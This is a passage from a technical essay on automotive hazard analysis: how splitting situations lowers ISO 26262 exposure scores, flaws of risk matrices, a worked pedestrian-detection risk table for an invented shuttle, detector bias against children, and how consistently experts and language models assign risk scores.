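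A transferability class is valid only for a stated fault and stated conditions, and the developer must report the number of tests and the lower confidence bound on the success rate. Shinde and colleagues also compare the intended class with the class that tests support. For example, a car designed to pull onto the shoulder (T1) may only be able to stop in its lane where the shoulder is blocked (T2). The developer must then qualify the claim, test further or exclude such roads from the operational design domain.

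The classes have no fixed thresholds yet. As with safe.trAIn's 1 per cent target, a developer who used the 99 per cent from C1 would have to deliberately trigger about 300 faults without a failed handover to support a claim for one type of fault in one set of conditions.

Transferability seems more useful as evidence that a design meets its level than as a way to set the level. Pezzano and colleagues rated the support function without crediting its internal safety mechanisms. If assessors credit a backup before they set the level, they will set a lower level and so require less rigour of the backup that justified it.

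### How splitting a situation lowers its score

Suppose a driverless car spends 12 per cent of its time on streets where pedestrians walk close to the lane. The hazard, rated S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, is that the car fails to brake for one of them. An assessor can enter this situation as one row or split it into several, assumed here for simplicity to have equal shares of that time.

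| Rows | Share of time per row | Exposure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all such streets | 12% | E4 | D |
| 4: day or night, dry or wet | 3% | E3 | C |
| 20: the same, for five types of street | 0.6% | E2 | B |

The car and the streets are the same in all three versions. If the failure causes 2 severe injuries per million hours on these streets, the overall rate is 0.12 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Twenty rows at 0.006 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ each add up to the same rate, but the developer of the twenty-row version may build the braking function to level B.

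In the platoon analysis, similar safety goals can be merged, and the merged goal takes the highest level among them. This limited the effect of splitting unintended braking by distance. The row for a vehicle less than a second behind got level A because such close following is rarer, even though that vehicle has to brake harder. The other row stayed at E4, so the merged goal is still B. The rule wouldn't help in the example above, because all twenty levels are B and the merged goal would be B too.

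Some divisions are legitimate. Stolte and colleagues first rated the road-works vehicle swerving into the motorway lane as D. They then separated steering beyond a set angle from steering within it. Steering beyond the angle kept the D, and a steering limiter has to prevent it. Steering within the angle fell to B because the vehicle enters the lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The two rows describe events with different controllability, and the limiter separates them.

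At this stage, Werling and colleagues divide situations only by conditions that change the consequences of a failure, and ignore those that merely make the failure more likely. By their reasoning, rain can obscure a camera's view but doesn't change what a collision does to a person. This rule is useful for learned components because a detector's performance depends on light and weather, so assessors will be tempted to divide situations by them. Those conditions belong in the estimate of the hazard rate.

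Adding up the risk over all rows removes the incentive to split them. Werling and colleagues compare the total with the risk from human driving. In their illustrative figures, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each of the twenty rows above contributes only 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and looks harmless alone, but their total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ exceeds the human rate.

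Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose basing the whole analysis on such totals. The developer sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries or deaths, and sorts all conceivable incidents into types that don't overlap, such as collisions with a pedestrian above 10 km/h. The contributions of all incident types to each class must add up to less than its limit. Assessors no longer have to list driving situations to set the safety goals, but they still need data on how often each type of collision injures or kills.

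Warg and colleagues also object that exposure isn't a fixed input for a driverless car, because the car's decisions affect which situations it meets. If engineers program it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will keep larger gaps and rarely need more than 4 m/s². An assessor who then scores hard braking as rare assumes that the planning software works, although a fault in that software may be the hazard being assessed.

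The frequency classes are also difficult to apply because they are based on ordinary drivers. If a situation arises once in 400 hours of driving, a private car driven 300 hours a year meets it less than once a year (E1), but a robotaxi driven 6,000 hours a year meets it 15 times (E3). With S3 and C3, E1 gives ASIL A and E3 gives ASIL C.

Assessors can also score exposure too high, and *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) warns that the standard's tables of example situations may lead to this error. Dividing a situation into finer scenarios can correct it, so an assessor who does this should show that the scenarios differ in severity or controllability and report their combined share of time.

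### A detector that works as designed

Suppose a depot worker in a grey coat bends over a parcel cage. The cameras record the scene clearly and nothing malfunctions, but the learned detector classifies worker and cage together as cargo. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and its hazard analysis part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from its scope.

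Guide words can still help an assessor identify this hazard. Pezzano and colleagues, for instance, list a truck that judges an obstacle to be further away than it is. But the level assigned to the hazard requires measures against design errors and hardware faults, and these would not stop the detector from mistaking the worker for cargo, even if engineers checked its code to level D.

Werling and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions behind the standard. One is that the specification is already safe. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction. The other is that engineers can correct every error they find. A requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, to within 1 metre, will always fail in some cases, however long developers work on it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing Autonomous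 Vehicles and AI* that AI plays a predominant role in localisation, perception and planning, so this affects much of an automated vehicle.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. These arise from "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification, as with the potholes, or limits in performance, as with the worker. It also covers foreseeable misuse and remote operators, but not faults that fall under ISO 26262.

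Under this standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which an insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour. In the depot, these might be the grey coat, the posture and the cage. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis to search for such conditions in a driverless car's surroundings. Engineers then revise the function and keep monitoring it after release, because new conditions will appear on the road.

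The scoring problems remain, however. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. Werling and colleagues add that ISO 21448 calls for developers of highly automated cars to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for each component, but does not explain clearly how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on AI, assumes that developers have already set these targets.

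BMW's approach starts with a single list of dangerous behaviours, whatever their cause. Unintended braking gets the same rating whether it comes from a flipped bit, a programming error or a misclassified image. The engineers then measure how often each component falls short and calculate what this means for the vehicle. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. After an allowance for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and the chance that at least two sensors miss the same person is:

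p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. As with the freight train, the saving in tests depends on the failures being independent of each other.

Both standards are under revision. ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from 2018, and drafts of some parts of the third are out for a vote. The 12-week ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026. DIN's *Road vehicles* project listing shows Part 3 at an earlier stage, as a working draft with the new title "Product development at the item level". ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, from June 2022, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* project for a second edition reached the working draft stage on 3 July 2026.

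## A complete table for pedestrian detection on an automated shuttle

ISO 26262 gives carmakers three columns, the classes for each and a rule for combining them. An assessor who uses all six columns has to define the scales before scoring. Small choices, such as the unit of a rate or the definition of magnitude, can change the result more than any later judgement about the vehicle.

### Where the columns come from

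The *Policy Recommendation Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Transport Authorities* (2025) contains no scales or tables for scoring risk. It comes from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank with 69 member countries that covers every mode of transport. ITF's ministers adopted it in May 2025 along with a recommendation on road safety, and these were their first policy recommendations, according to ITF's *Outputs* (2025). Under the AI recommendation, authorities should assess the risk of each AI system before they deploy it, including where the training data came from, how people use the outputs and whether employees rely on them too much. Each authority has to choose its own method for doing this. The recommendation is also mainly about systems authorities use themselves, for jobs such as planning, maintenance and traffic control.

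ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) is closer to the subject because it covers automated vehicles, mostly on roads. Its only table compares what people and machines are good at. Its most useful proposal for the exposure column is that authorities require operators to report incidents along with the distances driven and the driving environments. Stonham (2025), in *ITF's Red Flag warnings on AI*, describes another ITF report, which lists warning signs in how an organisation manages AI, such as a risk framework that stays the same while the AI system changes. These signs can prompt an assessor to add a row, but they don't supply a hazard rate or an exposure.

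The US whitepaper by Yu and colleagues includes a sample hazard table for AI in transport, with columns for context, function, hazard and potential harm. Its row on object detection combines two opposite errors, hitting undetected objects and avoiding objects that aren't there. These errors need separate rows in a six-column table because they endanger different people.

Most of the six columns come from the disaster model. The source column comes from system safety, and the practice of stating a rate with its unit comes from railway engineering. Nobody designed the columns as a set, so they can overlap or leave gaps.

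### Three rows for an invented shuttle

The shuttle in this illustration carries up to 12 people between a station and a hospital at up to 40 km/h. Nobody on board can drive it, and a learned detector finds pedestrians in the shuttle's camera images. The table's source and asset columns contain names, so they need no scale. The other four columns have five classes each.

| Class | Hazard rate: errors per encounter | Magnitude: speed of the impact on the body | Vulnerability: deaths per impact | Exposure: encounters per operating hour |
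|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 10 km/h | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 20 km/h | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 to 30 km/h | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 to 40 km/h | 1 in 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | Above 40 km/h | Almost every one | 200 |

An encounter is one occasion when one person comes within reach of the hazard. In every column except magnitude, each anchor is ten times the one above it in the table, and the assessor picks the closest anchor by ratio. The border between two classes is therefore about 3.2 times the lower anchor.

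| Source | Asset | Hazard rate | Magnitude | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training images of people at dusk | Pedestrian crossing the road | 3: misses 1 in 10,000 | 4: 37 km/h | 4: 1 death in 10 impacts | 4: 20 an hour |
| Person too close to the camera to fit in the picture | Pedestrian stepping in front of the shuttle as it leaves a stop | 4: misses 1 in 1,000 | 1: 5 km/h | 3: 1 death in 100 impacts | 3: 2 an hour |
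| Detection threshold set too low | Standing passenger when the shuttle brakes for nobody | 3: 1 false alarm in 10,000 | 2: 11 km/h | 2: 1 death in 1,000 impacts | 5: 200 an hour |

The vulnerability score in the second row is high for such a slow impact because the pedestrian may fall under the wheels. In the third row, the shuttle passes 100 bins, posters and other objects an hour that the detector might mistake for a person. With two passengers standing, that makes 200 encounters an hour. The shuttle makes one false emergency stop every 100 hours. If it brakes at 5 m/s² and a passenger slides forward a metre before hitting a pole, the impact speed is √(2 × 5 × 1) = 3.2 m/s, or 11 km/h.

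To turn a row into a risk, the assessor also needs the chance that an error leads to an impact. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices*, says that a matrix strictly applies to accidents, not hazards. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100 for the two pedestrian rows and 1 in 10 for the passenger row. The risk in the first row is then:

10⁻⁴ misses per encounter × 20 encounters per hour × 0.01 collisions per miss × 0.1 deaths per collision = 2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour

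Writing out the units helps catch errors. Misses, encounters and collisions cancel, leaving deaths per hour. If someone had entered misses per hour in the rate column, the result would be in encounters times deaths per hour squared. Those units are meaningless, so the assessor would notice that exposure had been counted twice. This check isn't possible with class numbers because they have no units.

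The second row comes to 10⁻³ × 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and the third to 10⁻⁴ × 200 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. On these invented numbers, braking when no pedestrian is there causes as many deaths as failing to see a pedestrian at dusk. Together the three hazards cause 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, or about one every 240,000 hours.

Real units also allow a comparison with human drivers. ITF gives a rate of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million miles in the United Kingdom. If the shuttle averages 20 km/h, the first row alone amounts to one death per 10 million km, which is 12 times the American rate and 31 times the British one. The comparison is rough, because the national figures include long motorway journeys with few pedestrians, and ITF warns against comparing human and automated driving unless the roads, weather and vehicles are alike.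 But with a gap this large, the operator should go back to the weakest number in the row. That is probably the 0.01, since a test on images can measure misses but can't show what happens after them. (The miss rate needs support too: about 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 1,500 operating hours.)

The numbers are most useful when somebody proposes a change. Suppose lowering the detection threshold further halves the misses and triples the false alarms. The two pedestrian rows fall to a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, the passenger row rises to 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the overall risk goes up by about 70 per cent. No class in the table changes, because a factor of two or three is too small to move any of these rates to the next class. An assessor with only the class numbers would therefore see no difference between the two settings.

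### How speed gets counted twice

The 1 death in 10 impacts comes from a curve that Brian Tefft fitted to American crash data for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2011. Tefft estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of death reaches 10 per cent at an impact speed of 23 mph (37 km/h), 25 per cent at 32 mph and 50 per cent at 42 mph. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander had published a lower curve in 2009, based on adults hit by the fronts of cars in Germany:

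P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h. The formula gives a risk of 2.7 per cent at 37 km/h and reaches 10 per cent at 52 km/h. With the German curve, the death rate in the first row falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and its vulnerability class drops from 4 to 3. Neither curve quite fits the shuttle, because a car usually strikes an adult's legs and throws the body onto the bonnet, whereas a flat-fronted shuttle hits the legs, chest and head almost at once.

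Vulnerability also depends on pedestrians' ages. Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph is about as likely to be killed or severely injured as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. A shuttle that serves a hospital will meet many older people, so a vulnerability score based on the average for all pedestrians may be too low.

Suppose an assessor defines magnitude by injury, with class 5 for "fatal", because that seems easier than estimating a speed. Vulnerability already includes the chance of death, so the same death counts in two columns. On the German curve, reducing the impact speed from 50 to 30 km/h lowers the risk of death from 8.3 to 1.5 per cent, a factor of 5.6. If the assessor derives both columns from that curve and multiplies them, the apparent improvement is 5.6 squared, or about 32. The operator would then greatly overestimate the value of a lower speed limit and might choose it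 over a better camera.

Even when magnitude is defined as a speed, multiplying by both magnitude and vulnerability counts speed twice, because the assessor used the speed to find the vulnerability on the curve. The calculation for the first row therefore leaves magnitude out. The table still includes a magnitude column so that readers can see which point on the curve the assessor used and redo the row if the speed limit changes.

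Alternatively, magnitude could be an average adult's chance of dying at the given speed, and vulnerability could be the ratio of this person's chance to that adult's. If the adult's chance is 0.1 and a child is three times as likely to die, the child's row would have a magnitude of 0.1 and a vulnerability of 3, which multiply to 0.3. Either method works, but a table that mixes them across rows can't be sorted by risk.

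### Multiplying the class numbers

Yu and colleagues write that assessors may rate severity and probability on their industry's scales and then multiply the two. This works if the values are amounts, such as numbers of deaths and probabilities, but multiplying class numbers can rank two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose each step in all four columns means a factor of ten.

| Hazard | Rate | Magnitude | Vulnerability | Exposure | Product | Sum |
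|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 54 | 11 |

A is two steps below B in rate, two steps above it in magnitude and one step above it in exposure. The differences in rate and magnitude cancel, so the remaining step in exposure gives A ten times the risk of B, although multiplying the scores ranks B first.

Multiplying the scores can misrank hazards because equal steps in class have unequal effects on the product. Each step means ten times the risk, but going from class 1 to class 2 doubles the product, while going from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter. A single low score therefore lowers the product too much. A hazard scored (1, 5, 5, 1) has a product of 25 and one scored (3, 2, 3, 2) has a product of 36, yet the first carries a hundred times the risk. Rare and violent accidents typically have scores like the first hazard's. ITF tells authorities that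 catastrophic harm can deserve attention even when its probability is low, but multiplying ranks tends to push such harm down the list.

The ranking also shouldn't depend on which end of the scale gets the 1. Some organisations use 1 for the worst class, as the FTA does for severity. If we reverse all four scales, A becomes (5, 1, 3, 3), which still gives 45, and B becomes (3, 3, 3, 4), which gives 108. A lower score is now worse, so A comes first. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel showed in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014) that a ranking can depend on the direction of the scale and the width of the classes.

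Adding the class numbers, as in the shortcut for ISO 26262, avoids both problems as long as each step up a class multiplies the value by the same factor. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does this for ships. In the IMO matrix that MOD reproduces, a frequent minor accident scores 7 + 1 = 8 and an extremely remote catastrophe scores 1 + 4 = 5. If each step is tenfold, the frequent minor accident has a thousand times the risk of the catastrophe.

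An older British defence standard, also in the MOD guidance, uses letters instead of numbers but follows the same logic. If we number its six likelihood classes and four severity classes from the lowest up, the letter in each cell depends only on the sum of the two numbers. A frequent but negligible accident (6 + 1 = 7) is in class B, and a remote but critical one (3 + 3 = 6) is in the less serious class C. Multiplying would give 6 and 9, which would reverse their order.

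Even adding the scores gives a wrong result if the table leaves out a factor. The three shuttle rows add up to 11, 10 and 10, excluding magnitude because it would count speed twice. The second and third rows tie, although the third is ten times as deadly, because the chance that an error leads to an impact is 1 in 10 for the standing passenger and 1 in 100 for the pedestrian. An assessor who wants to add scores must either add a seventh column for that chance or define the hazard rate as impacts per encounter.

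### Cox's objections and the case for matrices

A sum computed correctly is still imprecise. In one example from MOD, a likelihood band runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ accidents a year and a severity band from 1 to 10 deaths. Risks in the cell where they meet range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ deaths a year, so two hazards in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The shuttle table is less precise because it combines three columns whose classes each span a factor of ten. The classes in its first row fit any risk from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, a factor of 1,000, even if the chance of a collision after a miss is known exactly. Adding columns therefore makes the combined score less precise, although it makes each row easier to understand.

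In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox started from the modest requirement that every hazard in a red cell should carry more risk than every hazard in a green one, where risk is probability times consequence. This rules out many colourings of a grid whose axes start at zero. No cell in the lowest row or column can be red, because each includes hazards with almost no probability or almost no harm. A red cell also can't share an edge with a green one. Risk rises along the edge, so a hazard just on the green side near the high-risk end carries more risk than one just on the red side near the low-risk end.

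Cox concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent). They can also put very different risks in the same class, and sometimes rank the smaller risk higher. When probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because its ranking is worse than a random one.

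Suppose, for example, that probability and consequence both run from 0 to 1, with each axis divided at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above it. Now suppose that for every hazard on the list, its probability and consequence add up to 0.75.

| Probability | Consequence | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
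| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Every hazard rated "medium" carries less risk than every hazard rated "low", so a manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one who chose the order at random.

Defenders of matrices mostly don't dispute the mathematics. The consultant Julian Talbot, in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?*, values the matrix as a simple way to make risks visible and help managers decide. MOD recommends it as a coarse sift early in a project, to identify which hazards engineers should analyse in detail, and points out that non-specialists can read it. MOD also concedes much of Cox's criticism, saying that a matrix can't show whether a system meets a numerical target, doesn't help anyone understand the total risk, and shouldn't be the only technique for complex or high-consequence hazards.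 It suggests drawing error bars instead of a single point, which would at least show the thousandfold range in the shuttle's first row.

A stronger defence is that well-designed matrices have logarithmic axes. Tenfold bands have no zero, so the lowest row no longer contains hazards of negligible risk, and cells with the same sum lie on a diagonal of roughly equal risk. A five-by-five grid of this kind is certain to rank two hazards correctly if their sums differ by at least 2. If hazards were spread evenly over the 25 cells, 61 per cent of pairs would meet this condition, far more than Cox's figure.

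But real hazards aren't spread evenly. Engineers redesign a system that has frequent catastrophic failures, and few people bother to record rare trivial ones, so the hazards left on the list tend to lie near the middle diagonal. If all hazards are spread evenly over the middle three diagonals, the share of pairs that can be ranked with certainty falls to 19 per cent, and if they all lie on the middle diagonal, it falls to zero. Cox's negative correlation is therefore a problem for logarithmic matrices too. These matrices can separate hazards that need analysis from those that clearly don't, but can't rank the serious ones.

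### When the detector misses the people most likely to die

All the calculations so far multiply one average by another, which is accurate only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people the shuttle encounters are adults and 10 per cent are children. Suppose also that the detector misses children more often than adults, and that children are more likely to die if hit. For simplicity, assume for now that every miss leads to a collision.

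| Group | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Deaths per collision | Deaths per encounter, weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Children | 10% | 10⁻³ | 0.3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 100% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ (average) | 0.12 (average) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ (total) |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the true figure is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 70 per cent higher. The average for vulnerability treats the people the detector misses as if they were typical of everyone it encounters, when in fact more than half of them are children. For two groups, the missing amount is:

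share of adults × share of children × difference in miss rate × difference in deaths per collision

= 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.0009 × 0.2 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵

If either difference is zero, the error is also zero, and the assessor can safely use averages. With 20 encounters an hour and 1 collision per 100 misses, the shuttle would cause 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, but a row based on averages would show 4.6 × 10⁻⁶.

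The average also hides the fact that children are a tenth of the encounters but 77 per cent of the deaths. ITF uses a very similar hypothetical to argue against judging automated vehicles by total deaths alone. It expects that the public would resist automation that reduced deaths overall if most of the people still killed were children or emergency workers. It also cites a European Commission expert group, which recommended that automated vehicles should not increase the risk to any category of road user. An operator can't check this if the table has only one row for all pedestrians.

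Separate rows for adults and children solve the problem in real units, but not necessarily in classes. On the shuttle's scales, adults score 3 for rate, 4 for vulnerability and 4 for exposure (18 an hour), and children score 4, 4 and 3 (2 an hour). Both rows add up to 11, although the children's row has more than three times as many deaths. The children's death rate of 0.3 is slightly closer to 0.1 than to 1, so it gets the same vulnerability score as the adults' lower rate.

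Studies have found that detectors miss children more often than adults. Martim Brandão added age labels to a standard set of images for *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms* (2019) and tested 24 leading detectors, all of which missed children at a higher rate. Those detectors are now old, but Xinyue Li and colleagues found the same pattern in eight newer ones in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), using images with more than 20,000 age labels. The proportion of undetected children was 20 per cent higher than that of adults.

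This supports the direction of the difference in the example but not its tenfold size. Even if the 20 per cent is a gap in percentage points, say from 25 to 45 per cent, children would be missed less than twice as often. These tests also count misses in single images, while a shuttle takes many images of a person as it approaches. A detector that misses a child in one image may detect them in the next, or it may fail in all of them for the same reason, so the ratio per encounter could be smaller or larger than the ratio per image. An operator would have to measure the ratio per encounter on recorded approaches to children, and there may be few of these.

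Size probably explains part of the gap. A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 31 metres takes up as much of the image's height as a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres. If the detector needs a figure of that height, it detects the child 19 metres later than the adult. A shuttle travelling at 37 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 27 metres for the adult and only 8 for the child. A wet road or a late reaction could use up those 8 metres, so, as on the freight train, a detection should count only if it comes in time to stop.

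Dependence can also make a row look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the shuttle spends half its hours in a pedestrian zone, where it meets 36 people an hour at 15 km/h, and half on a road, where it meets 4 an hour at 37 km/h. Suppose also that a collision kills 1 person in 250 in the zone and 1 in 10 on the road. Averaged over the hours, exposure is 20 encounters an hour and vulnerability is 0.052, which with the first row's other numbers gives about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. The correct figure is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, almost four times lower, because most encounters happen where the shuttle is slow. An operator relying on the averages might move the shuttle out of the pedestrian zone to reduce exposure, although about three-quarters of the risk is on the road.

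## How consistently experts and language models assign the scores

One assessor supplied every score in the shuttle table. A second, equally competent assessor might have entered different classes, and then the ranking of the hazards would depend on who filled in the table. Few researchers have tested whether assessors agree on scores for vehicles. The closest test applied the severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) classes of ISO 26262 to a vehicle much like the shuttle.

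### Twelve engineers and a driverless pod

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes a workshop with 12 people who assess automotive safety. Eight were specialists who had joined international committee discussions on ISO 26262. In three groups of four, they rated a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. In each of four rounds, each group had 25 minutes to agree on scores for two hazardous events. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds and handed out written scoring rules after the second.

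| Round | Scoring rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, all three groups agreed on the top severity class, S3, for the pedestrian event. S3 leads to QM only if exposure is E1 or E2, meaning a few times a year at most, or if controllability is C0. The two groups that arrived at level C must have chosen E3 or E4. So the experts disagreed about how often a slow pod comes close to people, or about whether those people can step aside. Khastgir and colleagues had expected everyone to choose E4 and wrote no rule for exposure, but for this event exposure varied more than the other two scores.

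The agreement on level A in the last round is weaker than it looks, because one group scored severity S2 and the other two S1. Practice could also explain the agreement just as well as the rules do, since the groups were discussing the event for the fourth time, with the same moderator at each table, and no group worked without the rules for comparison.

The rules derived severity from the type of obstacle and the speeds, and controllability from braking strength, distance, time to collision and speed. The organisers had shortened the rules for the workshop, so participants made their own assumptions about missing details, such as whether the pod hit something head-on or from the side.

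Assessors who all follow the same rule correctly can still all be wrong. The workshop's rules give a score of S0, no injuries, when a pod hits an almost stationary pedestrian at 10 km/h. The simple rule in *SAFARI*, the benchmark for language models, gives the same event S3. Combined with E4 and C3, S0 produces no safety level, while S3 produces D. The workshop's controllability rules also rate some situations as harder to control below 11 km/h than otherwise identical situations between 11 and 16 km/h, which seems backwards.

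### How much agreement is chance?

The percentage of matching scores can be misleading when most hazards get the same level. In the truck platoon analysis, only two of 43 hazardous events were above QM. Suppose two assessors each pick two events as above QM, but not the same two. They agree on 39 of 43 rows, or 91 per cent, and on none of the rows that need work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

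κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each assessor assigned levels at random in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the platoon example, pₑ is also about 91 per cent, and kappa is −0.05.

Workplace safety researchers have larger samples. *Inter- and intra-rater reliability of the OCRA checklist method* reports a study in which 11 ergonomists learned a checklist for repetitive arm work and used it to rate ten filmed tasks on five risk levels. Two ergonomists chose the same level 39 per cent of the time (kappa 0.43, with partial credit for near misses). When each ergonomist rated the films again, they chose the same level as before only 45 per cent of the time (kappa 0.52). The ergonomists disagreed with themselves almost as often as with each other,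 so replacing one assessor with a better-qualified one may not help much.

*Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* shows how much correcting for chance can matter. Ergonomists using one three-level method repeated their own rating 73 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.22. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 65 per cent agreement.

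Scores from risk matrices are no more consistent. *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment* compares several matrix-based methods using Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement that works for any number of assessors. Alpha was below 0.6 in most cases, both between analysts and for the same analyst at different times. The hazard an organisation tackles first could therefore depend on who scores the hazards and when. These studies concern workplaces, where assessors can watch the task. A detector's future misses are harder to observe, so there is little reason to expect better agreement in transport.

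### Within one point of the median

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a looser test of agreement. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to dangerous capabilities, in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study such as this one, experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their scores. One question was how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" vulnerable. A rating reached consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were on the median itself. (A supplement to the study puts the second figure at 50 per cent.)

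Saeri and colleagues rate transport together with trade, warehousing and utilities. They name information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and hotels, farming and entertainment as among the less vulnerable, but the group that includes transport is on neither list. An assessor couldn't copy that group's rating into a six-column table, because the study's definition of vulnerability includes exposure, which would then count twice.

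The study also asked how vulnerable different groups are, such as AI developers and the general public. Experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Part of the gap may come from the consensus rule. The median can only be 5 if at least half the answers are 5, so these ratings nearly meet the second condition automatically. (The first condition works the other way, since only answers of 4 and 5 are within one point of 5.)

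A one-point difference matters more when several scores combine into a level. For example, a hazard with median scores of S2, E3 and C2 is rated ASIL A. An assessor who scores each column one class lower gets QM, the lowest rating, and one who scores each column one class higher gets ASIL D, the highest.

Assessors also disagree about the level when their scores are less extreme. Suppose 65 per cent of assessors choose the median class in each column, 20 per cent the class below and 15 per cent the class above. All three columns meet the consensus rule, but if the choices are independent across columns, 39 per cent of assessors arrive at level A, 36 per cent at QM and 25 per cent at B or higher.

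### Language models as assessors

A company might hope to get more consistent scores from a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) describes an early comparison with promising results, in which two groups of four engineers analysed the same automatic emergency braking system. One group worked by hand and took 100 hours. The other reviewed and corrected the output of a generative AI tool and took 20 hours. The paper reports that the manual group covered 80 per cent of the hazards and the other group covered 100 per cent, but it doesn't explain what complete list of hazards these percentages are based on.

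It also doesn't compare the two groups' scores, and the AI-assisted ones are questionable. Ten of the 18 hazardous scenarios are at level D, which requires an exposure score of E4, meaning the situation arises on almost every drive. E4 fits highway driving but not an imminent collision, which most drivers experience a few times a year at most. Changing the exposure score to E2 would lower the level to B.

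*SAFARI*, from September 2026, tests the scores directly. It contains 3,000 hazard analysis cases from industrial projects, all about one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. The road, weather, speeds and other road users vary. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case independently, agreeing on about 90 per cent of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

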